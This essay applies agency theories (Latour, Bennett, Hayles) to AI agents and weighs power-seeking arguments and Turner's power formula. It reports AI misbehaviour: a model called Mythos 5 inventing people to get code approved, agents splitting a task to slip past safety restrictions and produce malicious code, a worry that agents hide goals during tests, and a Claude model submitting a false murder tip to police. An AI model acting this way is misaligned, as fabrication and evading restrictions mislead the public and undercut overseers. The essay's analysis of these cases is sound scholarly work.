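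But most of these features bear on whether there is a single lasting agent, not on whether a system is pursuing a goal at a given time. A thermostat meets Perrier and Bennett's conditions much better than an AI agent does. It has a clear boundary, lasts for years, and does the same thing every time, but it still can't cope with crossed wires. Perrier and Bennett say that their conditions are necessary for agency but not sufficient. They also accept that experiments must largely settle how much harm the pathologies do. The results so far are mixed. In Everitt and colleagues' tests, the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of each model. Turning a grid on its side didn't disrupt GPT-OSS-20B's behavior, but adding a useless key did.

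Another objection comes from *enactivism*, which holds that agency depends on the way living things are organized. Fourie describes three conditions that many enactivists use. An agent must produce and maintain its own boundary, whereas an observer decides where a thermostat's boundary lies. The agent's standards of success must come from its own need to go on existing. It must also actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims toward food. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions in 2024 and concluded that the language models of the time were not agents.

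Newer models would do no better, because the argument isn't about ability. If the shop owner's agent never finds the fault, the shop loses customers, but nothing happens to the model. By this standard a bacterium is an agent and the planner is not. The standard may be right for someone asking whether anything can go well or badly for a system itself, but it doesn't help predict what will happen when the wires are crossed, because it puts the thermostat and the planner in the same category. An AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing power, and shut down if it didn't, would be a harder case for enactivists, because its survival would depend on its success.

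## The argument that goal-directed AI proves these theories right

If current AI agents belong with the planner, it may seem that the people who wrote decades ago that things can act were right and their critics were wrong.

1. Latour, Bennett and Hayles denied that only people act.
2. AI agents now act, in a sense that even the critics of these theories have to accept.
3. So the theories were right.

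These theorists did reject the view that only humans have agency. In *Accidental Agents*, Crowley (2022) calls this rejection the "fundamental axiom" of Latour, Bennett and the political theorist William Connolly. Hayles rejects that view too, since she counts trees and trading programs as cognizers.

Whether critics have to accept that AI agents act depends on how each critic defines agency. Malm grants that a meteorite makes a difference but counts that as mere causal impact. For him, agency requires a mind, which Crowley takes to mean, specifically, the capacity to project into the future. An AI agent that chooses an experiment for its likely result seems to have that capacity, so Malm would have to accept it as an agent or say what else a mind needs. Hornborg limits agency to living things, so he would not have to accept an AI agent as an agent, whatever it did.

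Even against Malm, the argument uses "act" in two senses. For Latour, something acts if it makes a difference, but Malm would have to accept that AI agents act because they pursue goals. If they do pursue goals, anyone who denied that only people do was right. But that doesn't make the theories' reason for denying it true. Suppose someone thinks there is life on Mars because everything is alive, including rocks. If a probe found bacteria there, he would be right about Mars, but he would have no more reason to think rocks are alive. Chimpanzees that sharpen sticks had already cast doubt on the idea that only people pursue goals, though AI agents would be a new kind of counterexample because they are artifacts.

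"Right" can also mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. The theories might be right about what exists, offer the right method for studying it, or just be useful for describing AI today.

### What AI can confirm about a theory that covers speed bumps

A theory gains little support from an outcome if it would also have fitted the opposite outcome. Suppose, for example, that in 2005 someone thinks three theories are equally likely to be true. According to the first, whatever makes a difference acts. According to the second, only people can pursue goals. According to the third, which resembles the views of the early cyberneticians, any suitably organized system can pursue goals, and engineers can build one.

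She then estimates how likely machines are to pursue goals through long tasks by 2026 if each theory is true. She puts the probability at 5 percent for the theory about people, 80 percent for the cybernetic one, and 50 percent for the theory about making a difference, which predicts neither outcome. When 2026 comes and machines do pursue such goals, she applies Bayes' rule. She multiplies each theory's starting probability by her estimate for that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and the theory about making a difference ends up at 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.80), or 37 percent.

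| Theory | Probability in 2005 | If machines pursue goals by 2026 | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever makes a difference acts | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Only people can pursue goals | 33% | 4% | 58% |
| Any suitably organized system can pursue goals | 33% | 59% | 12% |

The success of AI badly undermines the theory that only people can pursue goals, but most of the plausibility that theory loses goes to the cybernetic theory. The theory that agency means making a difference becomes hardly more or less plausible. Someone could hold it together with the cybernetic theory, but the gain in plausibility would then come from the cybernetic part.

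A defender of Latour might reasonably say that 50 percent is too low, because if no deep gulf separates people from things, we should have expected machines to do more and more of what people do. Raising the figure to 70 percent would raise the theory's probability to 45 percent after AI's success, but it would also mean that AI's failure would have lowered it to 21 percent. It is hard to see how failure could have counted against Latour's test for an actor. Useless AI agents would still have made a difference by losing investors a great deal of money, so they would still have counted as actors.

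Latour did not treat intelligent machines as evidence for much. Venturini (2023), a sociologist who had worked with him, found only one text by Latour devoted to AI, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. In it Latour says "I don't understand the fuss about futuristic machines at all". He points out that an earth-mover shifts far more soil than a man with a shovel. People build machines because they want them to be more powerful than themselves, he says, and he thinks the same is true of intelligence.

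A year earlier, IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Latour described the match as one form of Homo sapiens against another. Kasparov had centuries of chess tradition behind him, and Deep Blue had a memory full of old games and the work of hundreds of programmers. This description applies ANT well and gives the programmers fair credit. But Deep Blue was among the best examples of a planner built by then, and Latour saw it only as another case of people and things acting together, which he already saw everywhere.

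Venturini divides ANT into two claims, that whatever acts is an actor and that nothing acts alone. People who think AI has proved the theory right usually point to how long AI agents work without help, which fits the second claim badly. Venturini uses that claim to argue against the idea of autonomous AI. He says that nothing ever breaks free from anything, and that AI relies on engineers, investors and the many people who write and label its training data.

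He is right about the reliance, but something can depend on others and still do what they never asked. A teenager who lives on his parents' money may still go where they told him not to. Mythos 5 needed servers, electricity and a scaffold to act, and in its security test it used them to invent people. AI agents are therefore consistent with ANT's claim that nothing acts alone, but their independence is hardly evidence for it.

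AI could more easily contradict theories that distinguish kinds of agency. Crowley reports that Connolly wrote in 2010 of "proto-agents" and "minimal agency" in nature but reserved "complex agency" for humans. The best-known capacities of current AI are a reason to doubt that part of his theory. The evidence is more favorable to Hayles, who held that a system can interpret information flexibly without being conscious. If AI agents aren't conscious, their success supports her, because anyone who disagreed should have expected programs to get stuck long before they could repair a website. But she also likened computers to the quick, nonconscious part of the mind, and when an AI agent spends an afternoon tracking down a fault, that looks more like deliberate reasoning.

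Latour often said that ANT is only a method. If it is, AI can neither refute nor confirm it.

### Less to unlearn

The case for ANT as a method is stronger. Researchers who had assumed that machines are only tools had to drop that assumption before they could study what AI agents do, while those who had left the question open could start right away.

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, observes, for example, that criminologists have mostly treated AI as a tool for their own research or for crimes that people plan. In Germany's gasoline market, however, pricing algorithms learned independently to keep prices high together. An investigator who assumes that only people collude will look for messages between gas station owners, and may find none, but won't examine how each algorithm responded to the others' prices.

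Some researchers already had a way of looking at machines that needed little adjustment when AI agents appeared. In 1985 the sociologist Steve Woolgar called for a sociology of machines, which would make intelligent machines themselves a subject of study. Thirty years later, two researchers used ANT to describe botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control, as hybrids of people and machines that commit crimes together.

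ANT does have this advantage, but other approaches share it. McCarthy was willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat in 1979, and people can notice that gasoline costs too much without a theory of actants. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, also leave open who can be an agent. They treat agency as a status that people grant to one another and might grant to machines. Timaite and Castelle, who favor this approach over ANT, mention a study in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others didn't.

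The idea of a license may work better than ANT for studying how people come to accept a machine's decisions, because it makes that acceptance the thing to explain. But it tells us less about the machine. If the shop owner withdraws her agent's permission to change the website, the agent loses its license but can still write a repair.

An open method should also leave its users free to find something new. Lee, in *Reassembling Agency* (2025), follows ANT's rule of not deciding in advance who acts, and has studied bioscience laboratories on and off since 2011. In some of the work, scientists watch limbs regenerate in a handful of animals and rely on their close knowledge of each one. In other work there is too much data for that, so they remove noise with algorithms, which often come from other laboratories. Whoever imports an algorithm also imports its designers' choices. This useful observation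 applies equally to a firm that buys an AI model.

Lee concludes that AI continues statistical practices that go back to the 1700s and doesn't break with earlier science. That may be right about software that cleans data. But Lee also says the article aimed to discuss AI as part of a continuum, so this conclusion is unsurprising. The scientists who studied limb regeneration decided what to try next. AI models can now make that decision, and on some research problems they do it more efficiently than experts. A researcher without prior commitments would want to find out whether this is a break.

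So ANT's users may also have had something to unlearn. Latour compared thinking machines to earth-movers, and Lee compares AI to statistics. Both comparisons sensibly guard against hype, but someone who makes them by habit will be slow to notice a machine that really is different.

### What the theories add to a description of AI

Whatever these ideas prove, several recent writers use them to describe AI. Readers can test their work by asking what it adds to a plain description.

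In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio (2025) draws on ANT and new materialism to look beyond the model and its user, which are often all that discussions of language models cover. Puzio considers how people and materials produce a model, how it appears in everyday devices, and how it affects its users' bodies. This brings in workers, large technology firms and the environment, which are easy to forget when AI seems to have no physical form.

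Venturini gives examples of the people involved. Firms have paid workers in poorer countries small sums to label data. After early models trained on text from the web picked up racist stereotypes, developers asked human evaluators to judge the models' answers and used these judgments in training. These evaluators are part of the reason a model declines to insult someone.

Puzio's approach therefore adds a reason to keep looking after the obvious parts of the story have been identified. The vocabulary of agency adds less, since a journalist could report on the labor, the firms and the electricity without calling a data center an agent, and readers would miss nothing. Puzio also wants to draw attention to how these agencies differ, and a single word for all of them isn't enough to show that.

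Campedelli gets more out of ANT because the subject is AI agents that interact with one another. Campedelli uses three of its ideas. Symmetry is a reason to examine the whole network when something goes wrong, not only the programmers. Mediation means that each agent changes what it passes on. Translation is the process by which agents adjust their interests and roles to one another.

One of Campedelli's cases shows why this helps. In an experiment, several AI agents got around safety restrictions by dividing up a task, and together they produced malicious code that none could have produced alone. Someone who checked each agent separately might have found nothing wrong. The harm came from how the agents combined their work, which is what researchers using ANT would examine.

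The same attention to connections suggests that AI may drift away from human behavior. Campedelli notes that developers are running short of good public text written by people and have begun to train models on text written by other models. If this continues without enough human text, models may start to behave in ways people find unfamiliar. Venturini stressed in 2023 how much AI depends on what humans write, but that dependence may weaken as models depend more on other models.

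Still, a plain description can explain a lot here too. Campedelli takes many of the cases from a report by AI safety researchers, who had already sorted the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Campedelli remarks that the word "criminology" never appears in the report's nearly 100 pages and that sociology is mentioned only once, in a reference. The remark is meant to show that criminologists should join in, but it also shows that the safety researchers found the problem without much help from social theory.

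Schreiber proposes a more general, shared "grammar" for describing what people and AI systems do together. It would use "actant" for both and define agency by effects. Schreiber also suggests that a two-part model of human and machine may be too simple, and that what emerges from their interaction should count as a third part. Suppose the shop's agent reports that the double charges come from an old payment form, and the owner decides to replace the form, which she hadn't planned and the agent hadn't proposed. A log of her requests and the agent's replies would contain everything that happened, but it might not show that the task had changed. Latour's example of a gunman whose goal changes when he picks up the gun was an early version of this idea.

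### Borrowed goals

The main objection to this work is that much of what it says about AI in particular doesn't come from these theories. Campedelli wants criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool, because it has become more autonomous. But in ANT, nothing is only a tool, so on its terms alone criminologists should have counted a burglar's crowbar as an actor long ago. To explain why AI agents deserve special attention now, Campedelli takes the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability from Floridi and others, and adds the ability to make decisions and carry out complex plans.

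Campedelli's classification of crimes by groups of agents also relies on intentions. In one imagined case, criminals build a team of agents in which one finds likely victims on social media, another befriends them, a third gets their passwords and a fourth moves the money. In another case, investment assistants that nobody designed to cheat discover deceptive ways to use their clients' funds. The cases differ in what people meant to happen, and ANT's principle of symmetry was supposed to let analysts start without that distinction.

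Schreiber also borrows a distinction from computer science, between *operational autonomy*, doing a set task without outside control, and *behavioral autonomy*, controlling one's own behavior on the basis of internal states or self-imposed goals. A thermostat has operational autonomy, and an AI agent that sets itself subgoals has at least some behavioral autonomy. ANT doesn't make this distinction. Schreiber also says that agency is more than cause and effect because it implies "authorship", which means being both the cause and the occasion of something. But he doesn't require an author to be a person, and a loose rock that sets off a landslide might qualify, so the distinction between kinds of autonomy separates AI agents from rocks better than authorship does.

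The objection has less force against Puzio, whose main subject is what models are made of and connected to.

The best reply comes from Latour, who wrote that ANT's vocabulary was poor on purpose and even called its poverty "ridiculous". Words such as "association" and "translation" were meant to keep researchers from imposing their own terms on the people they study, not to replace those people's richer words. Latour admitted that he and his colleagues had not always managed this, and thought that their vocabulary had been too rich, if anything. On this view, "goal" and "plan" belong in a study of AI agents because engineers and users need these words to do their work, and a researcher who adopts them is using ANT as Latour intended.

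This is a good reply, and it means that nobody has to choose between ANT and talk of goals. But it also limits how much the success of such talk supports ANT. Latour compared ANT to perspective drawing, which an artist can use to record a scene but not to predict what shapes she will find there. If engineers supply the word "goal" and it turns out to describe AI agents well, then the engineers were right about goals, and ANT's method of letting people describe things in their own terms was sound.

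In one respect, the method suits AI agents better than the nonhumans Latour wrote about. He said that researchers should learn from actors "not only what they do, but how and why they do it", but he had to imagine what a door-closer would say. A researcher can ask the shop owner's agent why it tried a second repair and get an answer, although she should check that answer against what the agent did.

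## The argument that AI shows their notion of agency to be too flat

For Latour, a speed bump and an AI agent are both actors, and Bennett would say both have the power to produce effects. The argument that this is a weakness is roughly as follows.

1. A useful notion of agency should help us work out what something will do when an obstacle blocks its path.
2. A thermostat and a planner differ in exactly this.
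3. ANT and Bennett's theory of vibrant matter describe the two alike.
4. So their notion of agency is too flat to be useful here.

Even if the argument succeeds, the theories could still be true. They would, however, leave out differences between kinds of agency that matter for some purposes.

### What a lock will stop

A landlord who doesn't want the heating to run in July can switch off the boiler. The thermostat may still call for heat on a cool night, but the heating stays off. It is harder for the shop owner to keep her AI agent from reading customers' records while it looks for the double charges. If she withdraws its permission to open the file, the agent may carry on without the records, ask her for access, or find the same records in a backup copy. If she knows only that agents and thermostats both make a difference, she has no reason to think about the backup.

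In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook calls this kind of problem *negotiating* another system's agency, which means continuing to achieve one's own goals while dealing with it. A runner who meets a growling dog, for instance, may take another path. Crook describes systems by eight properties, including goal-directedness, flexibility, learning and having a body. Software that recommends videos scores high on goal-directedness because training has shaped all its choices toward keeping people watching. It scores very low on having a body and fairly low on autonomy, since it acts only in response to users.

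Crook worries about this combination because people recognize agents largely by their bodies and by movements they start themselves. A viewer may therefore not be on guard against software that has neither but is good at keeping him up late. ANT has an advantage here because its researchers don't decide in advance what can act, so they won't overlook the software for lacking a body. But the viewer also needs to know what the software will do when he resists. If he ignores one kind of video, it can offer him another, whereas a speed bump has no other way to slow a driver who isn't worried about damaging his car.

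The usual reply is that ANT describes events and was never meant to predict them. Latour wanted sociologists to practice "describing not disciplining", and he didn't think a mediator's effects could be deduced from their causes. This is a fair defense of some studies. For example, a sociologist studying why small shops stopped hiring programmers may not need to know how an AI agent handles a locked file.

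But a purely descriptive method has a drawback even for sociologists. *What has become of critique*, a defense of sociology against Latour, praises ANT's analytical precision but objects that he and his colleagues gave up criticism too quickly. Criticism often depends on prediction. For example, anyone who blames the owner for leaving the backup unprotected has to claim that she could have foreseen what the agent would do.

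### One obstacle is not enough

The claim that thermostats and planners respond differently to obstacles needs qualifying. A thermostat compensates for an open window, and a planner that can't correct its model fails when someone crosses the wires.

Some devices also get around obstacles without planning. A robot vacuum that turns at random whenever it hits something will usually escape from under a table. One with a map of the room will escape too, and someone who watches each robot deal with one table may not see the difference. She will see it if she rearranges the chairs to leave only one gap. The first robot bumps around until it happens to find the gap, while the second updates its map and goes there.

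So the two kinds of device behave differently across a range of obstacles, though they may respond to any particular one in the same way. To tell them apart, an observer has to know or guess what each would do in situations that may not have happened yet.

### The sheepdog and the fence

Critics who find Latour's notion of agency too flat can cite his remark that a billiard ball hitting another might have "exactly as much agency" as a person gazing at someone's face in a smoky pub. The remark is mostly about how to write good accounts. Latour was attacking sociologists who think an account becomes concrete as soon as it includes people, and he told them to listen to how players talk about their unpredictable billiard balls. Still, if someone blocks the view of the person in the pub, that person may lean to the side to see past them, which a billiard ball would not do.

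ANT's defenders can say that this equality is only where an inquiry starts. Latour didn't think the social world was level, though he titled one chapter of *Reassembling the Social* "How to Keep the Social Flat". He wanted to explain its huge inequalities of power, and thought sociologists had failed to explain them because they left out objects. In one of his examples, a shepherd and her dog look like a social relation, but a barbed-wire fence keeps the sheep in the field more persistently than the dog's barking does.

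Latour is right that the fence works all night without tiring. But if a sheep finds a gap, the dog can run around and head it off, whereas the gap in the fence stays open until the farmer repairs it. Researchers using ANT can easily record the fence's advantage in durability, because Latour looked for whatever makes human arrangements last longer and reach further. A researcher who starts without assumptions can also discover the dog's advantage in dealing with surprises, but only if she has some way of noticing and describing it.

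Latour's distinction between mediators and intermediaries doesn't separate a well-trained sheepdog from a sound fence. If the question is only whether the sheep end up in the field, both are intermediaries, because both reliably produce that result. But the dog is reliable because it varies what it does, while the fence always does the same thing.

His idea of opposed programs of action is more promising. In his story about the seat belt, the driver defeats one device after another, and each time the engineers, never the belt itself, come up with the next one. Researchers using ANT could ask of any such struggle where the next move came from after each setback. When a thermostat fails, the next move comes from the family or a repairman. When the shop agent's first repair broke something else, the agent's log shows that the next move came from the agent, while the owner was asleep. Researchers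 can ask this question without first settling what a goal is, and they can answer it from traces such as the log.

The charge that ANT describes thermostats and planners alike is too strong. Its definition of an actor treats them alike, but a researcher using its method can find the difference. Critics can still fairly object that the definition does not require her to look for it.

Bennett can't rely on the same defense, because she makes a claim about what matter is like, not just about how to study it. Her best defense is Spinoza's idea of a complex body, which distinguishes the dog from the fence. But it also groups a heating system with the planner, since both compensate for disturbances, and Bennett doesn't explain how their ways of compensating differ.

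The charge of flatness mostly doesn't apply to Hayles, because her five criteria exclude thermostats. A narrower objection is that her criteria don't distinguish something that plans from a sunflower.

### What leaves no trace

Latour's demand for traces looks like a more serious obstacle. He held that an agency that leaves no trace is not an agency, but much of what the shop owner wants to know is how her agent would act in situations it hasn't faced. If the agent never meets a locked file, there will be no record of whether it would have looked for a backup.

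But Latour's own test depends on what would have happened otherwise. When he compares driving with and without a speed bump, one of the two may never have happened on that road. He also suggested several ways to study what objects do when their role goes unnoticed. Researchers can watch engineers design something, watch newcomers struggle to use it, study accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, or go back to the archives. If all of these fail, he recommends fiction, in which he includes "counterfactual history" and thought experiments. He evidently did not object in principle to asking what would happen under other conditions.

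For his comparison, Latour takes an object away and looks at how everyone else manages. Tests of goal-directedness leave the object in place and change what its actions lead to, for example by crossing a thermostat's wires. Removing the thermostat shows that it matters to the family, because they get cold, while crossing its wires shows whether it can correct for the change. Researchers using ANT could do both, since each is a trial that leaves traces.

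It is harder to say what they may conclude from the result. Nobody can observe a goal directly, and Latour distrusted hidden causes. He complained that sociologists package social forces with "no control window" for checking what is inside. But he accepted that natural scientists refer to invisible things when this helps them account for the trickiest details of what they study. We can justify referring to a goal in the same way. If we suppose that the agent is trying to stop the double charges, we can explain why it gave up one repair and began another, and predict that it will try something else if the second fails. If it stops after one attempt, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

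The geographer Andrew Barry examines this kind of inference in *What Is an Environmental Problem?* (2021), an article about the strengths and limits of ANT's reliance on what researchers can observe. According to the summary on PhilPeople, Barry draws on the philosopher C. S. Peirce's idea of *abduction*, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to something that would explain it. Emerging environmental problems often lead people to infer hidden causes, which may or may not be the real ones. If fish die in a river, for example, people may suspect the factory upstream.

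One of Latour's own examples also shows that a trace can reveal that something is there without revealing what it is. He says that even Hamlet needed to hear a noise to detect Polonius behind a curtain. But Hamlet mistook him for the king and killed him.

AI agents can complicate a trial in a way that rivers and fences can't. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a common worry that systems with undesirable goals may have an incentive to hide them. If the shop's agent had a goal of its own that the owner would reject, it might behave well in her tests to hide it. How far a researcher can trust the trace of a trial therefore depends partly on whether the thing she tested has goals, so she can't safely ignore that question when she designs the trial.

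### Adding power-seeking to Latour's list

Latour listed things that objects can do short of fully causing an action, such as allowing or blocking it. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (*Thesis Eleven*, 2026) argues that the list should also include seeking power, and uses this idea to discuss existing chatbots. This addition could answer the charge of flatness, because seeking seems to require more than making a difference.

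The aim of the article is to separate the idea of power-seeking from apocalyptic talk about AI. Bareis and Ackerl, who reviewed writing on existential risk, also think such talk has consequences now, because it affects policy decisions and can lock them in. According to Human-IST's *New paper* (2026), a university notice about their review, a significant portion of the writers they studied rely on anthropomorphic ideas of AI, and some attribute consciousness or sentience to it.

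That criticism may be fair to those writers, but the main argument about power-seeking doesn't require AI to be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version in 2012, which Thorstad quotes. Bostrom held that certain things, such as resources and continued existence, would help an agent reach almost any goal, so many intelligent agents with different goals are likely to pursue them. This thesis is called *instrumental convergence*.

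The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a longer argument on this idea in 2021. He expected that by 2070 it would be possible and profitable to build powerful AI agents, and that agents with suitable goals would be much harder to build than agents that only look attractive to use. Some would then seek power over people, and the problem would grow until humanity lost control altogether, which Carlsmith regards as an existential catastrophe. Like Bostrom, he thinks AI would seek power as a means to something else.

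Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goal with the claim that the agent will pursue power. The first can be true without the second. A thermostat has a use for more power, because a bigger boiler would help it keep the room at 20 °C on the coldest nights. But it will never try to get a bigger boiler, because it has no way to compare a winter with one to a winter without. A planner might try, if it could order equipment.

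### How much power is worth having

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues defined power mathematically in 2021, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In slightly simplified notation, their definition is

**Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E [ V(s) − R(s) ]**

- *s* is the situation the agent is in.
- *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets for being there now, which depends on its goal.
- *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward it could collect from now on, including the present one.
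- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.
- E takes the average over the different goals the agent might have.

Suppose that each situation is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the agent, independently of the others. If someone shuts the agent down, it stays in one situation forever, and its power is 0.5. If it can instead choose any of three situations and stay there, it can take the best, which is worth 0.75 on average. With nine situations, the average is 0.9. Turner and his colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, situations with more options give an agent at least as much power for most of the goals it might have, so it usually does better to avoid being shut down.

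The formula measures how well the best possible chooser could do in a given position, not whether the thing in that position can choose well. A thermostat connected to a city's whole power supply would be in a powerful position, but it would still apply the same rule.

Thorstad doubts that these results tell us much about what AI will do. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the mathematics implies that going there is the best choice for most goals. Engineers could then make dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between one harmless state and another, then counting an agent's options is a poor way to predict its behavior.

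Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own goals, regardless of what most other possible goals would favor. Even if power would serve one of its goals, that goal has to compete with others. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent could also want some power without wanting nearly enough to disempower humanity.

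Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rationality biases it toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its own desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad's case is weaker where it relies on a model's answer to a hypothetical question. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused, for good moral reasons. That is evidence that the model understands the objection, but an agent's stated intentions can differ from its behavior when a task is hard and an improper shortcut is available. Mythos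 5 invented people to get its code approved, which is better evidence of how such systems behave under pressure, though it comes from a single test.

Thorstad and the writers he criticizes disagree about which goals AI agents will have and how strongly the agents will pursue them. They can disagree about this because they all treat power-seeking as something an agent does to achieve a goal.

### Two ways to gain power

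The verb "seek" doesn't fit well with the others on Latour's list. A ramp allows a wheelchair user to enter a building whether or not it is trying to do anything. But seeking something usually means trying to get what one doesn't yet have, and Pickering attributed this orientation toward the future only to people.

Two cases show why the choice of meaning matters. In the first, a chatbot becomes popular, investors put money into the firm that makes it, and the firm builds more data centers. Schools and offices come to rely on it. The chatbot gains a great deal of influence although it only answers questions, and it would answer them the same way if the investors left.

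In the other case, an AI agent has to finish a long calculation by morning and is running out of computing time. It asks for more and is turned down, so it opens a free trial account with another company. This agent gains far less power than the chatbot, but it gathers resources because its task requires them, and it finds another source when the first is unavailable.

If "power-seeking" covers both cases, it doesn't distinguish them and is open to the same charge of flatness. Limiting the chatbot's influence means dealing with investors, schools and the firm. Limiting the accounts it can open would achieve nothing, though that might be exactly the right restriction for the other agent. If the term covers only the agent that makes the calculation, it separates the cases, but only by returning to Bostrom's idea that power is a means to a goal. It would then exclude most of the everyday influence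 of chatbots.

A defender of the article could say that the whole combination of chatbot, firm and investors seeks power, as Latour credited a flight to the Air Force. This is reasonable, since a firm does look for new investors when the old ones leave. But it does so because of what its managers do, so the example doesn't show that the chatbot seeks anything.

Something can also pursue a goal without gaining power. A guided missile corrects its course to reach its target and is destroyed when it arrives. The popular chatbot gains a lot of influence without pursuing it. How much power something gains can therefore vary separately from how far it pursues a goal, so one scale can't measure both.

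## Responsibility and power when people, firms and AI agents act together

When something goes wrong, people have to decide whom to blame and what to change, and their decisions may depend on which theory they use to work out who acted. A small incident in Philadelphia is a good test case because many people and things contributed to it and the main facts are public.

### A false tip about a murder

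On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model it sells. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for help with unsolved killings, and the model submitted a tip through the site's form.

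In a homicide tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic's Claude model wrote that it might have information and remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

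The police site's spam filter caught the tip, so investigators never saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs only on September 28. It told the police on October 7, and they called the delay unacceptable. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. It described the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

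### Four accounts of who acted

By Latour's test, the model acted, and so did everything else that made a difference, including the program that picked the pages, the instructions that didn't mention forms, the police form and the spam filter. A researcher using ANT would list the places where a small change might have changed the outcome. Anthropic could have tested the model on copies of web pages, or added one line to its instructions. The police could have asked people to confirm a phone number, though that might scare off real witnesses. The spam filter, which is easy to overlook in a story about a lying AI, kept the tip away from detectives and probably also helped it go unnoticed for so long.

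Latour would also ask what work people had handed over. Anthropic's staff had left the choice of page to chance and the choice of task to the model, so nobody at the company seems to have decided to send a model to a page about a murder.

Bennett would point to much the same mixture of people and things, but would add her idea of a trajectory. A test that sends a model to random pages and lets it submit forms is heading for an incident of this kind, although nobody is aiming at one. If one page in 100,000 has a form where a false statement could do harm, a million visits would reach about ten such pages. This suggests looking at the whole testing program as well as what went wrong on the night of July 18.

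For Hayles, the form is a noncognizer, while the model, the detectives and Anthropic's staff are cognizers. The spam filter might also be a cognizer if it learns from earlier spam. She would look at how each cognizer interpreted the information it received. The model seems to have treated the page as material for an exercise, although real people read the answers. The log recorded the event on the first night, but nobody interpreted the record correctly for ten weeks. Her approach therefore suggests getting information to someone who can act on it, for example by alerting staff whenever a model submits a form.

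A goal-based account starts with what the model was trying to do. It was probably trying to finish a task it had made up for itself, and none of these reports mentions any sign that it wanted to mislead detectives. At least two explanations remain. The model may tend to fill any form it meets with plausible text, or it may have been set on completing its task and filled in the form only as a means to that end.

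Researchers could test whether the model is trying to complete the task or just filling in forms by giving it a copy of the site with a broken submit button. If it is just filling in forms, it will probably give up or move on to something else. If it is trying to complete the task, it may look for an email address and send the tip there.

The answer matters for prevention because a rule against submitting forms would be enough for the first kind of model, but the second might obey the rule and use email. According to Fortune, Anthropic uses the word "persistence" for the way its models often worked around restrictions. The false tip doesn't obviously fit that description, since the published accounts mention no restriction that the model had to get around. But if persistence is common in these models, a list of forbidden actions is weak protection. Anthropic said it was changing its training.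 It also took a step that works against both kinds of model, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### Sharing responsibility

In his discussion of the gunman, Latour concluded that the various actants must share responsibility for an action. This could mean that each of them contributed to the result, or that each should answer for it. The spam filter contributed to what happened in Philadelphia, but it cannot give reasons or try to do better next time out of respect for a victim's family. The people who wrote the model's instructions also contributed, and they can do both.

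Responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide up, so a long list of actants doesn't have to leave less of it for each, though critics may worry that it does. If two people separately put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup, each is fully responsible for the murder. Latour's list could therefore include the filter, the form and the page-picking program without reducing Anthropic's responsibility. His method often leads from a thing back to the people who made it, as in his account of the speed bump.

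It doesn't tell anyone how to judge those people, though. The chancellor got what she wanted from the speed bump, but nobody at Anthropic wanted a false tip. An investigator therefore has to ask what they should have foreseen, since people can make a difference without being able to foresee it.

In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett goes further than Latour and argues that individuals cannot bear full responsibility for their effects because they never produce them alone. She considers strong claims about personal responsibility false and therefore somewhat unjust. She would have liked to name deregulation and corporate greed as the real culprits in the 2003 blackout, but felt she could honestly say only that corporations are one place where people can try to make reforms.

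Bennett keeps the idea of responsibility but places it in how people respond to the assemblages they belong to. She suggests they ask themselves whether to leave one that is likely to do harm. She expects moral outrage to continue, but thinks a politics that consists mainly of condemnation does little good.

Her question about leaving is a good one for engineers. When Anthropic cut its tests off from the live internet, it withdrew from such an assemblage. Her argument against blame is less convincing, because people can have a duty without being in full control. If a swimmer gets a cramp and drowns while the lifeguard is looking at his phone, he is to blame because his job was to watch the water. This is true even though he didn't cause the cramp and the current may have done more than he did to drown her.

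The same is true of the delay that angered the police. Anthropic ran the test and kept the logs, so it was in the best position to notice the tip. After finding it, the company took nine more days to tell the police. It may have had good reasons, such as checking for similar cases, but only people at Anthropic could give them. Dwelling on how many things contributed to the tip would draw attention away from the delay, in which the model played no role.

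### When a firm can say that the model did it

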